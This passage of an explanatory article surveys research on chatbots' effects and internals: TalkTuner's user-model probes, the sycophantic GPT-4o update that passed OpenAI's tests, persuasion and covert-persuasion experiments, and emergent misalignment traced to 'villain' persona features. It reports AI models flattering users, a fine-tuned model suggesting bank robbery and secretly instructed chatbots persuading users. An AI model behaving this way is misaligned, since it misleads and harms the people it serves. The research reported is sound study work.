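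These results weaken the objection to TalkTuner, because the stereotypes are partly in the models, where a dashboard ought to reveal them. But the original probes may still exaggerate the stereotypes, and users can't tell from the display whether an assumption comes from the model or the probe.

A probe can also correctly read an attribute that has no effect on the answer. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tried to measure the connection between attribute and answer more directly. They gave five open-weight models pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with hints about the user's race, gender or age and one without, then asked for five film recommendations. For each pair, they compared the difference in activations with the difference in recommendations.

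The hints significantly changed the recommendations in 31 of 45 combinations of model and group. Hints that the user was Black or a child had an effect in all five models, while hints that the user was White had no effect in any of them. Larger differences in activations usually went with larger differences in the recommended films when the recommendations changed a lot, with correlations as high as 0.87, but the correlation was weak when the recommendations hardly changed. A display based on this measure could therefore warn users when an assumption is affecting the answer they get, which is more useful than listing everything a probe can detect.

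Yan and colleagues also found evidence against Chen's team's assumption that the model represents each attribute independently. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, such as race and gender, the recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects. Removing the signal for one attribute often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes increased stereotyping. Whether the removal also affected other attributes depended on the model and the attribute. Moving one of TalkTuner's controls may therefore change more than the user intended.

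### Can a display mislead?

Even a display that works may not help people make better decisions. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested this at the MIT Media Lab. Their display showed the chatbot's own traits, so it was closer to the system model than to the user model. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half saw a chart, calculated from the model's activations, that predicted how empathetic, flattering or truthful their chatbot would be.

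People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 6.0 out of 7. But they revised their instructions no more often than the others, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They reported more trust in the chatbot, at 5.6 compared with 5.1. If the chart increased their trust without helping them judge the chatbot, it may have made some of them too trusting.

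The evidence for this is weak. Trust was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to show a significant difference, and the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ significantly between the groups. Even if the chart had no effect, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference 40% of the time, though these ten overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide. The task was also easy, and people had only ten minutes to chat. One participant learned something useful from the chart. It showed that the chatbot was not prioritising honesty despite explicit instructions, and the chatbot then gave false information.

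The chart's reliability also varied between traits. Karny and colleagues tested it with instructions that called for different amounts of each trait. The amount explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for the tendency to make things up. Users would probably find a warning about invented facts more valuable than a formality score, but the chart measured the tendency to invent facts least reliably. A polished design can hide such differences, and people at the Harvard workshop raised a related concern that interfaces simplify complex systems in ways that obscure them.

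Researchers are also applying the method to the chatbot's own behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites TalkTuner and tests probes for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in a small Llama model. A dashboard indicator for deception would need much stronger evidence than one for the user's age, since people might rely on it to decide whether to believe an answer.

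### Privacy and the right to correct a guess

TalkTuner makes a chatbot's existing user model easier to exploit. It turns thousands of activations, which mean nothing to an advertiser, into labels such as "upper class, 85%" that are easy to store and sell. Three of the study's participants worried about targeted advertising. Weaver quotes an example from Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, in which a car dealer's chatbot works out during a friendly conversation how much a customer is ready to spend.

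Zittrain proposes asking or requiring companies to tell users what their models "believe" about them and to let users correct mistakes. Making corrections could itself reduce users' privacy if they have to tell the company more about themselves. Chen and colleagues argue that their controls lessen this problem because they change the model's activations without adding personal details to the chat history. In a commercial product, though, the company could record the settings.

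Some companies already explain part of what they infer about users. Viégas and Wattenberg mention Google's Why This Ad, which has given general information about ad targeting since 2011, and the music service Pandora, which can describe the features of songs that it infers a listener likes. Both offer these explanations on request, using categories that people designed. The start-up Goodfire and the non-profit Transluce have built displays and controls for features inside chatbots, though these do not explicitly show a user model.

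ChatGPT's memory feature can save a user's name and use it in later chats, as Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) explain in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. OpenAI lets users view and delete saved memories. But deleting a name would not stop a model from estimating the user's gender again from the words in the next conversation, and the list of memories would not show that estimate.

Dashboards might also help people misuse a chatbot. Someone trying to make it say something harmful could watch the display to see which messages were working. Viégas and Wattenberg accept this risk but expect the benefits to outweigh it. They compare the display to a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast they can go but makes driving safer in general.

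### Why the work happened at Harvard

The project depended on companies. Meta provided the open-weight model, and OpenAI's models generated many of the conversations and graded the results. Harvard gave the researchers freedom to spend time on a question with no obvious product at the end. According to Weaver, the lab worked on the system for two years with no launch date. Because university researchers have the right to control their own work, no product manager could redirect them.

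The prototype's purpose was also unusual. In *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas told a machine-learning workshop in December 2024 that she believes interpretability can make neural networks safer only if ordinary people, as well as experts, can use it. An engineer who wants to fix a model can study its activations without designing a display for the public.

A company selling chatbots would also have to worry about sales, which the Harvard team did not have to do when publishing the Hawaii example. The company's dashboard might tell a paying customer that the chatbot had classed them as poor, and using the controls might show them that richer customers got better travel advice.

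However, the project also had ties to companies. The paper lists Viégas and Wattenberg under both Google Research and Harvard, with a note that they did the work at Harvard. The model whose biases they exposed came from Meta, one of Google's competitors. Another member of the team, Kenneth Li, had a grant from OpenAI, and other support came from Harvard fellowships and charitable funders. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Google turned the project down, so the case shows that a university suited this work, but not that a company would have stopped it.

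OpenAI was studying a closely related question at about the same time. In a study that appeared in October 2024, Eloundou and colleagues attached different names to the same real ChatGPT requests and compared the answers. The study covered six models, 66 kinds of task and millions of chats. Across random requests in English, fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs showed a harmful gender stereotype, although the rate exceeded 2% when an older model wrote stories. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality between male and female names.

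The two studies tested different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the experience of the three TalkTuner participants who got more detailed answers as men. A name is a fairly weak hint about the user, while TalkTuner's control pushes the chatbot's assumption about the user to its limit, and TalkTuner used a different company's model. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledged that changing names misses any bias that depends on what people write about and how they write, which is most of what TalkTuner's probes respond to.

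OpenAI had the better evidence on how often stereotypes appear in real use, and no university could have collected it. For privacy reasons, outsiders can't reproduce the results either, though they can apply the method to other models. Viégas and Wattenberg had wondered in 2023 whether ChatGPT has an internal model of the user's gender, but the study doesn't answer that because it examined only ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could look for such a model with the kind of probe Harvard used on Meta's model, but outsiders can't because they don't have ChatGPT's activations.

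## Who studies the effects of chatbots on their users

A model's activations and answers don't show how the answers affect the people who read them. If ChatGPT tells a user that they were right to shout at their sister, OpenAI has a record of the conversation but doesn't know whether the user later apologised. A psychologist could ask the user, but doesn't have the conversation. To measure the chatbot's effect, both would also need to know what the user would have done without it.

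Comparing heavy users with light ones can't show whether chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Randomly assigning people to different chatbots avoids this problem, but a university has to recruit and pay every participant, so its trials are usually too small to detect rare effects. If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent on a chatbot, a trial with 1,000 people would have a 37% chance of including no such person. Among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, there would be 500,000.

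OpenAI could search its records for those people and test different versions of ChatGPT on millions of others. But companies and universities have each devoted only about 0.4% of their generative AI papers to topics such as persuasion and sycophancy, so much of what outsiders know comes from a few large studies and one bad product launch.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon had to withdraw. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short first explanation, blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the decision to release the update in more detail.

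Users' ratings affected the update twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on whether users had given ChatGPT's answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, it ran an A/B test, giving some users the new model and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

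The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on what users liked. If people rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them more, and a test based on their ratings will show this as an improvement. Testing more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this bias.

OpenAI also asks expert testers to spend time with each model before launch. Some said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of those OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against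 good scores and happy users. It chose to launch the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its approval process for models and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models earlier and to announce even subtle updates. Outsiders can check whether a released model flatters people, but they can't see whether a tester's objection has since stopped a launch.

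These are unusually frank accounts of a company's failure, but neither reports how many people were in the A/B test or how strongly they preferred the new model. Neither estimates how the update affected its users.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Shortly before this episode, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional conversations with ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed real conversations and summarised a randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reported the trial in full.

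For the first study, OpenAI built 25 automated classifiers that used a language model to look for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. It ran them on more than three million conversations without anyone reading the conversations. It also collected 4,076 survey responses and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

Most of these heavy users rarely had emotional conversations. A given classifier typically flagged less than 1% of a person's conversations, but for a small number of people it flagged more than half. An average across all users would hide this small group, and a university study of a few hundred ordinary users might not include any of them.

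The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. They used ChatGPT accounts created for the trial for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and received $100. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and signs of addiction to it.

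Among people who spent similar amounts of time with the chatbot, those who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. These advantages shrank with heavier use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than conversations on topics people chose themselves.

People who used ChatGPT more also ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, so random assignment can't show that the extra use caused these changes. The correlation between use and change in socialising was also modest, at −0.22, so use accounted for about 5% of the variation.

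The trial had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so few of them resembled the heavy users in OpenAI's records.

Explaining the link between voice and emotion took both studies. Among ordinary users, most classifiers found signs of emotion three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users showed no clear increase in these signs. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

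OpenAI had more control over the research than MIT. OpenAI's researchers analysed the real conversations alone, and MIT's researchers only advised on the survey questions. The two groups designed, ran and analysed the trial together, and jointly obtained approval from an ethics board. OpenAI has published the instructions for its classifiers, so outsiders can use them on other conversations, but they can't check the results for ChatGPT.

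Phang and colleagues also explain why OpenAI did not run the trial on its millions of users. They think users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. That is a good rule, but it makes harm harder to study. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o launch do not mention asking people to opt in to the A/B test. A company may therefore find it much easier to learn whether people like a more flattering chatbot than whether it is bad for them.

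### What flattery does to people's judgement

Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon have since tested this second question. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people ask a chatbot about their quarrels. *Science* published it in 2026.

They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where Reddit users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. This selection is a little unfair to the models, since some of the verdicts may have been harsh, but it is hard to believe that Reddit users were wrong half the time.

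The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one, over eight rounds of messages. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

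This helps explain why OpenAI's A/B test went wrong. Users can prefer a chatbot that gives them worse advice, so their ratings won't reveal the problem. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it increases use of their products. That incentive isn't always decisive, since OpenAI withdrew its flattering model, but that model was flattering enough for people to notice and complain. A company might leave a less flattering model in place for years.

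Everyone in the experiment talked to either a flattering chatbot or a frank one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more confident and how much from frankness making them less so. The researchers also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, so they don't know who apologised. From outside OpenAI, they couldn't see how often ChatGPT's users ask about their quarrels, or whether people who get flattering answers actually come back more. OpenAI could find out both from its records.

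### Persuasion when people agree to listen

Persuasion is easier to study from outside AI companies, because researchers can ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, on a scale few universities could afford. Their four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or an AI. The UK's AI Security Institute supported the work, and several of the researchers belong to it.

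In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue. The human persuaders included debating champions and professional canvassers, and the best performers could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with an AI conversation about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) |
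|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

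Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well. Participants could hardly tell them apart, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by seven pence. A later survey found that most of these effects had faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

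Government institutes also withhold research data. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code but only 24 example conversations, because the institute does not allow them to share the rest. The transcripts often contain personal details, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Other researchers can therefore check the statistics but not examine most of the arguments.

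Outsiders can also compare rival companies' products. Few readers would trust such a ranking if one of the companies being ranked had produced it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

But in all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation they might never have started. The results show how well a chatbot can persuade someone willing to listen for a quarter of an hour, but not how often chatbots persuade people in ordinary use.

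### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Researchers at Columbia and Yale built their own chatbot service for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The app had web search and voice, and ran on models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

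The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. For the second, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

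The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the second group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested financial topics on the home page, but 40% of the group never saw a mention. Rarity isn't the full explanation, because the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations even among people who got an argument because of the secret instruction. A passing remark probably has a much weaker effect than a full conversation. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences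 about basic income totaled 54 words, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open one.

Some people in the second group seem to have noticed, since they were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried this might lose customers, so it has a commercial reason not to.

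A company could also train a model to be persuasive, rather than just instruct it as the researchers did, and could continue for years. But other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. Participants did know, however, that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

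Velez and colleagues had to rely on a company, Anthropic, to judge how often people raise politics on their own. They cite its analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, of which 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Even at that low rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would get about 10,000 requests for voting advice.

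### What gets in researchers' way

Such experiments are still rare. For *Studying People to Study AI*, researchers at the University of Toronto and McGill University surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them about the obstacles to research on human participants. Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, rated 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and difficulty finding participants at 1.8. Ethics rules were rated only 1.0. Technical researchers found these rules a greater obstacle than did social scientists and others who study AI's use in society, perhaps because technical researchers had less practice with them.

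Two academics said their labs gave them adequate funding, but a third lost a major grant and could not pay the estimated $300,000 for a study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI. Another interviewee said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Some students said their supervisors discouraged work with people. One planned to "shoehorn" social questions into a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research.

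A manager at one non-profit worked around its lack of formal ethics review by funding fellowships for university students, who could do the research under their universities' rules. Companies can also work around this problem, as OpenAI did for the trial with MIT. The one interviewee from industry pointed out another obstacle for companies, which is that developers update some models too often to test each version on people.

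Several interviewees doubted that companies' research was neutral, because companies gain from making their models look safe. However, 71% of the people surveyed worked in universities, so the study is much better evidence of how academics see companies than of the obstacles company researchers face. Most participants came through a single conference and lived in North America or Europe. Those who volunteered for an interview probably already liked research with people, so the study may have missed its strongest sceptics.

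### Which questions need which institution

Researchers need a company's data to find out how common a behavior is among its chatbot's users. Only OpenAI can count how many people treat ChatGPT as a friend, or tell whether that number rose after an update. Studying rare harms also requires the company's records, since a university would have to recruit an enormous sample to find a few cases. Outside researchers could check the company's methods if it gave them access, but they could not collect equivalent data themselves.

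Independent research matters more when the answer could hurt a company, or when the question is which company's chatbot is worst. University researchers can measure flattery or political bias in any public chatbot and watch for covert persuasion. A company can hide its instructions to a chatbot, but the arguments it uses to persuade people must appear in the chatbot's answers. Outsiders may therefore notice a change if they regularly ask the same political questions, which requires money and patience more than private data.

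The hardest questions require both access to the product and information about users' lives outside it. To learn whether a year with a flattering chatbot damages people's friendships, researchers would need to vary the actual product, record how people use it and ask about the rest of their lives. If they measured friendships only at the end, they would need about 27,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one from covert persuasion. Measuring friendships at the start as well would reduce that number, but researchers would still need a company's cooperation.

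A/B tests are a practical place to start. When a company tests a new chatbot personality on randomly chosen users, it could invite them and a comparison group to join a longer study. A university team could survey participants about their friendships and, with their consent, link the answers to the company's usage records. The OpenAI and MIT trial came fairly close to this, but it lasted only four weeks and did not use people's own accounts. The company would also need to agree, before anyone knew the results, to let the university publish whatever it found.

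## How findings move between universities and companies

University researchers who find a fault in a commercial chatbot can't fix it, because only the company can change the product. A company may invent a method and leave others to explain it, simplify it or find its flaws. The effect of either side's research therefore depends partly on whether the other side uses it.

### Channels

Findings spread most easily through papers, but readers need a model to test the ideas on. Companies and non-profits meet this need by releasing models and code. The Harvard team behind TalkTuner, for example, used an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI also lets customers *fine-tune* some of its closed models, which means training them further on the customer's own examples. This lets outsiders run experiments without seeing a model's internals.

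People who change jobs carry knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed. Hoagy Cunningham was the lead author of a September 2023 interpretability paper from outside the big AI companies, and eight months later was an author of an Anthropic paper on the same method. Such moves can also reduce what everyone else learns, since academics who move to industry then publish much less and patent more. Someone with two posts can pass ideas in both directions. Martin Wattenberg, who has worked at both Harvard and Google, was an author of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a paper led by Anthropic researchers.

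Joint projects, such as the OpenAI and MIT trial, give outsiders data they could not otherwise get, but only if the company agrees. Public auditors do not need the company's agreement because they test a product as any customer could. They publish the results with the vendor's name and rely on embarrassment to push the vendor to fix any problems.

### An audit of face-analysis software

In 2017 several companies sold software that classified people in photographs as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, so she was auditing her own employer's product.

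People with lighter skin made up about 80% of one existing test set and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type. Overall, the three products were right 88% to 94% of the time. They misclassified at most 0.8% of the men with lighter skin, but between a fifth and a third of the women with darker skin.

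The auditors sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names left out, and gave them time to respond. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

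| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

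The test set contained about 270 women with darker skin. Microsoft's software got roughly 56 of them wrong in 2017 and four in 2018.

The audit probably caused at least some of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their new versions, and all three companies improved most for the group the audit had singled out. But that group also had the most room for improvement, and the companies might have released better software that year anyway.

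Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a comparison group because nobody had tested them in 2017. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 49% that year, it would have improved by as many points as IBM without any audit. Lecturers at Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, have taught students that the companies nobody contacted did not improve. The follow-up can't show this, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they don't know how much the unaudited products had changed.

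It is also unclear how far the companies' improvements extended beyond the test. The auditors had not shared their photographs with the companies, but the paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its software to it. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini found.

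In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on the related task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. IBM's attempt to collect more varied training photographs created a new problem, because the company took them from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people pictured.

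In June 2020, after widespread protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years by then, but the paper alone probably did not cause those decisions.

### A surprising result about fine-tuning

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, a team led from the non-profit Truthful AI, reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this effect *emergent misalignment*. They found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

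Companies had contributed to the discovery. Betley's team adapted the insecure code from a 2024 study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and could train GPT-4o because OpenAI sells fine-tuning to customers. But customers can't see GPT-4o's activations, so the team could not examine them to find the cause.

OpenAI could, and it published a follow-up in June, about four months later. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance produced the same effect as training on code. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

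To find the cause, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into simpler components, called features. Theirs had 2.1 million. They worked in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
2. They strengthened each of these features in the original model to see whether it would start to misbehave.
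3. They weakened the most effective features in the harmfully trained models to see whether they would stop.
4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The most powerful feature was active mainly in quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several others related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the internet, and that training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

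The villain feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though the model still passed every misalignment test at that point. Misbehaviour became visible only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misbehaviour.

OpenAI's public summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), proposed building an early-warning system on this basis. Neither the summary nor the paper mentions any change to ChatGPT, and the visible result at OpenAI was more research. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied a model that inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs, a problem close to sycophancy. The same feature, associated with outrage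 and extreme language, was the strongest cause of both this behaviour and emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour showed that bad advice also weakens features linked to ChatGPT's usual helpful manner. Restoring the strongest of them brought misbehaviour below 1% in every model tested.

A researcher on an Anthropic fellowship started a similar project on open-weight models in May 2025, but stopped after hearing about OpenAI's work. The project still produced a write-up, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), which came with code and sparse autoencoders for two popular models.

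University researchers have since extended OpenAI's method using open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) at the University of Bonn applied it to four such models. By strengthening single features, they made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents from a public training set for the likely source of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI could have done this with its own training data, but outsiders could not have checked the result.

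Outsiders have also questioned the original finding. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. At first, the models in that study also recovered after a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for that, they could push the models back and forth repeatedly. This is a reason to check whether OpenAI's quick recovery had the same cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with similar misalignment scores may misbehave in quite different ways.

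### Sparse autoencoders

The tool OpenAI used has a much longer history. Researchers often find that a single neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* explored one explanation, which is that the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Concepts can share neurons because few concepts are relevant at any moment.

In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied a similar problem in vision. They looked for a "dictionary" of basic patterns from which one could build any patch of a natural image using only a few at a time. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model. In a 2022 forum post, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders for this.

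Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried this on small open-weight models. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations, x, and describes it with a longer list of feature strengths, c, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds the activations from the features. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training makes this loss as small as possible:

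loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α·(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term measures how much the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The second adds a penalty, scaled by α, for using features, so training favors using few of them.

Suppose a model has two activations, with values of 0.6 and 0.8, and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly from the first two features, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, or from the third alone, with a strength of 1. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.14 using two features and 0.10 using one. Training therefore favours the single feature, which is more likely to correspond to one concept if the model does store concepts as directions.

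Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responded only to apostrophes. When they removed it, the model became less likely to write the "s" that often follows one. They used an automated method that OpenAI had published a few months earlier to score how understandable their features were. The features scored well above those from older techniques in the model's early layers, but had little advantage in the last layer.

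The team behind this work belonged to small research organisations, including the non-profit EleutherAI and the training programme MATS, rather than to companies or conventional universities. Anthropic published its own sparse autoencoder paper the following month, too soon for either group to have copied the other. By May 2024 Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4o, which no university could have trained without that model's activations, had about 2 million features, compared with about 1,000 for a typical one in Cunningham's paper.

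Researchers then began to doubt that sparse autoencoders were worth further research. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported training detectors for harmful requests on some jailbreaks and testing them on others. A linear probe, the simple kind of classifier that TalkTuner uses, was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector limited to one sparse autoencoder feature failed on its own training examples. With about 20 features it learned those examples, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new ones. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it had found them useful for spotting flaws in its data.

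*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Max Tegmark of MIT worked on it with two of Smith's co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so the two results are not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) went further by testing autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from features that don't match the real ones.

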